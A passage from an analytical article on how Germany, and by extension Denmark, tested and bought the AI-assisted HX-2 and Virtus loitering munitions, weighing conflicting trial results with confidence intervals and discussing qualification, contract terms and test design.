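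The purchase programme runs until 2032, so Taiwan still has time to run these tests. It could fire some of the first Altius-700Ms at night and under jamming, and with fishing boats near the target if the software helps choose targets. It could use unarmed drones for the riskiest runs. If the contract allows, Taiwan could then make later deliveries depend on the results.

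## Germany's purchase of HX-2 and Virtus attack drones

Taiwan ordered its Altius-700Ms before it had published a trial of that model. Germany, by contrast, had several conflicting sets of results in February 2026 for two loitering munitions from German companies. The HX-2 had reportedly hit its target on all 17 flights in a German trial, but on only 5 of 14 missions in Ukraine. The Virtus had missed on all four attempts in October 2025, but in December the head of the German armed forces put its hit rate above 90%. Parliament approved both purchases but told the armed forces not to buy the drones in quantity until they had passed official tests.

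### What the drones' AI is for

The HX-2 is made by Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021. It weighs 12 kg, flies up to 100 km and reaches 220 km/h, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026). The Virtus is made by Stark, a Berlin company founded in 2024. According to STARK (2026), it has a range of more than 130 km and can fly for up to 90 minutes. It takes off vertically, and soldiers can reuse it in training.

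Helsing's software is meant to keep the drone on its route (midcourse guidance), find possible targets in the camera picture (visual target acquisition), and steer the drone into the target (terminal guidance). All three make the drone less dependent on satellite navigation and its radio link, both of which an enemy can jam. Virtus also navigates by camera.

A person still chooses what to attack. DW reporters watched a Ukrainian crew use the HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026 (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The software can pick out a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone then flies on by itself. The crew's commander said the software can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so a crew could waste a drone on a wreck. If the pilot loses the radio link after confirming a target, presumably nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian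 car drives up beside the target.

Helsing told Janes that its AI makes the HX-2 "immune to electronic warfare". The commander near Pokrovsk said the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to it. Even a drone that needs no radio signal can lose its target in fog or attack a decoy.

### The German and British trials

Fiorenza reports in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* that in April 2025 the German armed forces announced two contracts for loitering munitions, which combat troops would test first.

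A secret comparative trial took place in October at the Munster training area. HX-2 reportedly scored 17 hits in 17 launches and Virtus missed twice, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. The arms maker Rheinmetall, which was developing a rival drone, did not take part. The drones carried no live warheads, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report quoted by the German research group IMI, and the trial was also used to assess the software and train future operators.

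Both companies also took drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya that month, in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Stark brought four drones and launched two, and both missed by a wide margin, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Two people told the Financial Times that Stark would not let soldiers fly its drones, The Jerusalem Post reports. The Post also places 17 of Helsing's hits in Kenya and five in Germany, while Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* places 17 in Germany and five in Kenya. Most accounts put the 17 in Germany.

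Stark replied that its drones had crashed a hundred times and that this was how it developed them. According to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a spokesperson also said that Stark had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. If Stark launched only two drones at targets, most of these missions must have been something else, such as flights without a strike, so a buyer again has to ask what the seller counted as a successful mission.

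Many of the people Resilience Media interviewed defended Stark much as Anduril had defended itself, by treating failures as a normal part of development. Some were competitors, who would also suffer if armies lost patience with start-ups. The investor Nicholas Nelson thought buyers should be "a lot less forgiving" of poor performance in defence, because so much depends on it. Both views are reasonable at different stages of development. A prototype that misses its targets in October may be fine by spring, but the buyer needs a new test to find out.

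Germany held more trials, and in December the head of its armed forces, General Carsten Breuer, said that both drones had a more than 90% probability of destroying their targets, which he considered good enough to start buying. Kohanets and Frolova's account does not give the number of flights, which is needed to judge how precise that figure is. Ten hits in 11 flights would be 91%, but the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. With 182 hits in 200 flights, also 91%, the range would be about 86% to 95%. The armed forces added that every manufacturer taking part had scored direct hits, which would be true even if each had scored only one or two.

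### What went wrong in Ukraine

Germany pays for the HX-2s that Helsing sends to Ukraine. The German defence ministry obtained a count of attempts as well as hits, which Taiwan seems to have lacked for its Altius drones. The HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 evaluated missions. POLITICO saw the figures, and ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reprints its report. Most of the failures came from technical problems (unstable video, limits in finding targets, and rigid sensor systems) rather than Russian defences. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises a German newspaper's account, mentions touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres.

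Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming instead. The two explanations may overlap, because a crew that loses its video can't easily tell a weak transmitter from a distant jammer. The difference matters to a buyer because the maker can fix a bad transmitter once, but an enemy can keep changing how it jams.

A ministry presentation from November 2025 stated that only 25% of the HX-2s in one Ukrainian regiment's frontline tests had launched, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised by Kyiv Post. Three people told Bloomberg that the catapult was at fault. The presentation also stated that the drones lacked the components for all three AI functions. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, and Helsing rejected many of its findings, including the launch failures.

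The 25% launch rate and the 36% hit rate can't describe the same drones counted in the same way, because a drone has to launch before it can hit anything. Either the figures cover different drones or the 14 missions exclude failed launches. If failed launches were excluded, only about 9% of the drones that soldiers tried to launch would have hit a target (36% of 25%).

### Helsing's objections

Helsing told POLITICO that Ukrainian troops had used only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for a reliable judgement, and that hit rates usually fall in combat. But in a statement on 19 January, Helsing (2026) had described the same frontline use as a successful test, adding that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for use there and that the unit that tested it had asked for more than 1,000 more. Helsing's objection to the small sample is fair, but it applies equally to the company's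 own claim of success.

Soldiers who asked for another thousand drones probably find them useful, even if the drones often fail. But the soldiers were not paying for them, and may have expected Helsing to fix the faults. Helsing later listed a tank, a truck and two howitzers among the drone's hits, according to DroneXL. Those four targets are consistent with the ministry's figure of five hits in 14 missions.

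### Whether chance explains the gap

Small trials can give very different results by luck. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true hit rates that are plausible given the result. Its lower end is the hit rate at which a result this good or better would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have a 2.5% chance. For 17 hits in 17 flights, the lower end is the rate r at which r¹⁷ = 0.025, which is about 80%. The upper end is 100%, because no result could be better.

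| Trial | Hits | Share | 95% interval for the true hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HX-2, Germany, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| HX-2, Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| HX-2, Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% |
| Virtus, Germany and Kenya, October 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–60% |

The German and Ukrainian intervals for the HX-2 do not overlap. The 31 flights together produced 22 hits and 9 misses. If location made no difference, the chance that all nine misses would fall among the 14 Ukrainian flights would be about one in 10,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Helsing's objection that there were few flights does not remove the gap, because 14 flights are enough to rule out a 95% hit rate, though too few to tell a 20% rate from a 50% one.

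This calculation assumes that each flight succeeds or fails independently. If one bad batch of transmitters or one badly trained crew caused most of the failures, the 14 missions would be closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence. A buyer should therefore ask for the dates, crews and serial numbers as well as the total.

The same arithmetic applies to Stark's Virtus. A drone that hits 90% of the time would miss four times in a row only once in 10,000 sets of four flights. If Breuer's figure was right in December, either the drone had improved greatly in two months or the December trials were easier than October's. Stark may well have fixed a fault, since start-ups can change a drone quickly. An outsider can't tell which happened without knowing the number of flights and the conditions.

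### Conditions, versions and choice of missions

The conditions at Munster were probably much easier than in Ukraine. Crews on a training ground know that the target is there and that nobody is shooting at them. Film from the later trials showed the drones attacking a truck-sized target. The crew that DW visited in Ukraine hid in a shelter and chose a day with a good forecast. The motor failed to start at first, and the crew had trouble connecting the drone to its ground station. Then the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew had to abort the mission. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, in better weather.

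A trial in Lithuania, where the German brigade will use the drones, helps to separate these causes. American soldiers flew the HX-2 there in an exercise that included electronic warfare and scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 engagements, according to Army Recognition. So soldiers other than the German testers could make the drone work in difficult radio conditions. Army Recognition does not describe how strong the jamming was. The exercise also took place months after the reported failures in Ukraine, so Helsing had time to fix faults.

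The HX-2s in the trials may also have been different versions. POLITICO could not establish whether Germany was buying the same one that Ukraine had used, and Helsing declined to discuss its customers' configurations. If the early Ukrainian drones lacked the AI functions, according to the presentation, their pilots had to steer by a video link that kept failing. A version that guides itself on the final approach might have hit its target on some of those missions. The 5 of 14 result would then be weak evidence about the newer drone's targeting, but still a reason for concern about its launcher and video link. DW's reporters heard in March about software that could identify targets, so the Ukrainian version had probably changed by then.

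Stark said that its system in Ukraine used a reconnaissance drone to find the target and a separate munition to strike it, and that it was adapting the German and British versions to each country's needs. A Virtus hit in Ukraine therefore may not show that the German version can hit its target.

The Ukrainian figure also depends on which missions were counted. It covers "evaluated" missions, but the published accounts do not explain how the evaluators chose them. They may have looked mainly at failures, to find out what had gone wrong, or left out drones that never took off. Ukrainian soldiers in a state-owned video reported a hit rate of about 80%, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, again without a number of launches. The makers of a promotional film have even more reason than evaluators to choose successful missions.

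The drone's hit rate varies with conditions, so Germany needed to know the rate for the version it was buying, used by its own soldiers in the weather and jamming they would face in Lithuania. None of the results available in February 2026 showed this, though two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account.

### How many clean trials show that a failure is rare

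If a drone misses one time in ten, a commander can compensate by sending a second one. Other failures must be much rarer, such as a warhead exploding beside the crew or software switching its target from a tank to a bus. A short trial will usually include none of these failures, even if they are frequent enough to make the drone dangerous.

Suppose a failure has probability p on each flight. The chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean flights to bring that chance down to 5%:

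(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

The 17 clean flights at Munster rule out a failure rate above about 16% at this level of confidence. (The interval in the earlier table extends to 20% because it leaves only a 2.5% chance on each side.) They are too few to show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 flights. A single failure would raise the total number of flights needed to about 4.7/p, or some 4,700 for a rate of one in 1,000.

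Germany planned to pay about €270 million for some 4,300 HX-2s, or roughly €63,000 each, including ground equipment and other items. At that price, 3,000 trials would cost nearly €190 million if each destroyed a drone. Testers can reduce the cost by testing parts of the system separately, with large numbers of fuzes tried on the ground and the recognition software tested on drones that fly past civilian vehicles and land again. The software trials need to cover different vehicles and conditions to count as independent, because the software is likely to get all 3,000 pictures of one bus on one sunny morning right, or all of them wrong.

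Helsing had flown about 30 aircraft a week for two years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Germany supplying Ukraine with drones similar to Russia's Lancet* (2025). That comes to around 3,000 flights, apparently enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. But Helsing flew them to find faults and improve the drone, so they covered many versions and surely included failures. The flights are good reason to think Helsing tests seriously, but they would support a low rate for a given failure only if a single version had flown thousands of times without it, in conditions like those in which soldiers will use the drone.

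### What Germany agreed to pay for

The defence ministry asked parliament for a first purchase of about €270 million from each company, with large options. DroneXL, which cites documents seen by the Financial Times, gives the ceilings as €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, and asks why the company with the worse test record should get the larger one. The difference in drone prices may explain this. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the first €270 million would buy 4,300 HX-2s but only 2,200 Virtus drones. At those prices, each ceiling would pay for about 23,000 drones, so the ministry may have wanted the option of buying equal numbers.

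The parliamentary budget committee approved the first purchases on 25 February 2026 but capped purchases from each company at €1 billion. The ministry must also report on its spending and seek further approval, though reports differ on when. Großwald reports that parliament must approve each further order, while DroneXL (2026) mentions approval only once the combined total passes €2 billion.

For a buyer with conflicting evidence, the most useful condition is qualification, the official process for showing that a weapon is safe, works and has the intended effect. Parliament allows the armed forces to buy the drones in series only after they qualify, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). In November 2026 the firm orders covered only the munitions needed for qualification, so the 6,500 drones in the February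 reports seem to have been the planned first purchase, not a firm commitment. Stark has to deliver its several thousand drones within two years of qualifying.

This arrangement moves much, but not all, of the risk to the companies. POLITICO reported that the ministry planned to pay 15% of Helsing's contract in advance, or about €40 million. If Helsing could keep that money even if its drone failed, and would receive the other €228 million only if it passed, a 90% chance of passing would give it an expected payment of about €245 million. With a 20% chance, the expected payment would still be about €86 million, and the company would sign if the work cost less than that. A seller's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of a good drone. A young company may need the advance to build drones for testing, but the buyer then has to rely on the tests to tell good drones from bad.

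Much then depends on how strict the tests are, and the pass marks do not appear to be public. Suppose a drone must hit its target in at least eight of ten flights to pass. A drone with a true hit rate of 90% would pass 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would pass 17% of the time. If the company with the weaker drone could take the test three times without changing anything, its chance of passing at least once would be 42%. A company should be able to fix a fault and try again, but parliament ought to know how many attempts it made and what it changed between them.

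The contracts also include defined break-off criteria, which let the armed forces stop a project that is going badly, and an innovation clause, which obliges the companies to offer their latest technology. The innovation clause can undermine qualification, though, because new software puts the test results out of date. The armed forces should therefore repeat the relevant tests after each important update.

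Germany also needs to be willing to fail a drone, but the army is in a hurry because it wants its brigade in Lithuania to be fully operational by the end of 2027. Großwald's *HX-2 and Virtus Loitering Munitions Weeks From Qualification* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in late October 2026 that both drones were weeks from technical qualification. The HX-2 had not yet finished its live-warhead tests. A minister's forecast can put pressure on testers, even unintentionally. Having two suppliers helps, because the army could reject one drone and still equip the brigade with the other. Rheinmetall's drone is also due to go through qualification later.

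### The live-warhead tests

Stark's drone passed its live-warhead tests at the end of August 2026 and Helsing's in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) dates both to November. Much of the testing took place at Meppen, where the armed forces have a 200-square-kilometre range for weapons and ammunition.

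In the live-warhead tests, the drones had to hit set targets reliably, and the warheads had to go off properly and have the intended effect. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), a text from the armed forces' procurement press office, describes the tests and shows a Virtus diving at an old Leopard 1 tank. The trial at Munster could not have tested the warheads, because the drones there were not carrying live ones. Stark and the warhead's maker had already run their own live test in December 2025, according to STARK (2025), but this time the buyer ran the tests on its own range.

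The armed forces have not published how many drones they fired or how many hit. Even with five hits in five shots, the true hit rate could be as low as 48%. The testers may well have fired more than five, and they also have more informative measurements than a hit count, such as how far each drone struck from its aiming point. Outsiders know only that the results met a standard the buyer had set.

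Overall qualification was still under way on 19 November. The public accounts do not show whether it includes the conditions that caused trouble in Ukraine. A thorough programme would answer at least these questions:

- How often do the drones launch at the first attempt, with ordinary soldiers and in cold or wet weather?
- How many reach and hit the target under heavy jamming, under low cloud and at night?
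- How often does the software lock on to a civilian vehicle, a decoy or a wreck, and how often does the operator notice?
- What does the drone do if it loses its radio link after the operator has confirmed a target?

The first two questions need dozens of flights in each set of conditions. The third needs hundreds or thousands of varied encounters, most of which can end without an explosion. Engineers can answer the fourth partly from the design, but testers should also cut the link in flight to confirm the answer.

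The armed forces planned the first deliveries at the end of 2026 for training and exercises, and the brigade in Lithuania is to get its drones from 2027. Training before qualification ends is not premature fielding, because soldiers are still trying the drones out. It can also uncover faults that engineers miss, which is why future users have been involved in the tests from early on. Fielding would be premature if the brigade relied on the drones in its defence plans before the remaining tests were finished.

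### What Denmark can take from the German tests

Soldiers of Denmark's intelligence regiment in Varde were the first Danish unit to complete the Virtus operator course, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026), published on 4 December. In early 2026, Stark sold the Virtus to a NATO member in northern Europe it would not name, with deliveries from February to August (Lunden, 2026, *Stark inks Virtus deal with NATO member in Northern Europe*). If the customer was Denmark, it signed before Germany had tested the drone with a live warhead. Denmark does not appear to have published any tests of its own.

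A small country has good reason to use an ally's tests. Germany has a large test range, experienced testers and a contract that gives it access to the maker. It also has less reason to keep its results from Denmark than Ukraine has to keep its hit rates secret, since Germany and Denmark may have to fight the same enemy. But Denmark can rely on a German pass only to the extent that its drones, and the way it uses them, are similar to Germany's.

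| German result | What has to match | What Denmark should still check |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the warhead | Warhead, fuze and type of target | Storage and handling by its own soldiers |
| Launch and hit rates | Airframe, camera, software version and weather | Its own crews after a Danish course |
| Performance under jamming | Radio, software and strength of the jammers | Interference with other Danish equipment |
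| Mistakes in recognising targets | Software, vehicles and surroundings | Civilian traffic where Denmark would use the drone |
| The decision to qualify | The intended use and the risk Germany accepted | Whether Denmark accepts the same risk |

The warhead results should carry over best, because a charge that pierces a tank at Meppen will do the same in Jutland. The recognition results carry over worst, because they depend on software that Stark can change quickly and on what else is in the camera's view. Stark says it adapts the drone for each army, so Denmark's first question should be which version was tested. Denmark also needs to know the number of attempts and failures, not just that the drone passed.

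Denmark could check with a few flights whether the German results apply to its own drones. Suppose Germany shared a record of 190 hits in 200 flights, or 95%. Denmark could then fly ten of its own drones at targets, with Danish crews and in Danish weather. If they were as good as the German ones, at least eight would hit in 99% of such trials. If something about the Danish version or training had cut the hit rate to 50%, at least eight would hit in only about 5% of trials. Ten flights are too few to establish a 95% hit rate on their own, but they are enough to reveal a large difference from the German rate.

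Ten flights are too few to measure rare failures, and neither Germany nor Denmark is likely to see enough of them to do so alone. The two countries could pool their records. If German crews made 1,200 flights a year with one version of the Virtus and Danish crews made 300, together they would reach 3,000 flights in two years, while Denmark alone would need ten years. They would have to define a failure in the same way, record every attempted launch, and restart the count when Stark changed a part or software that could affect the result.
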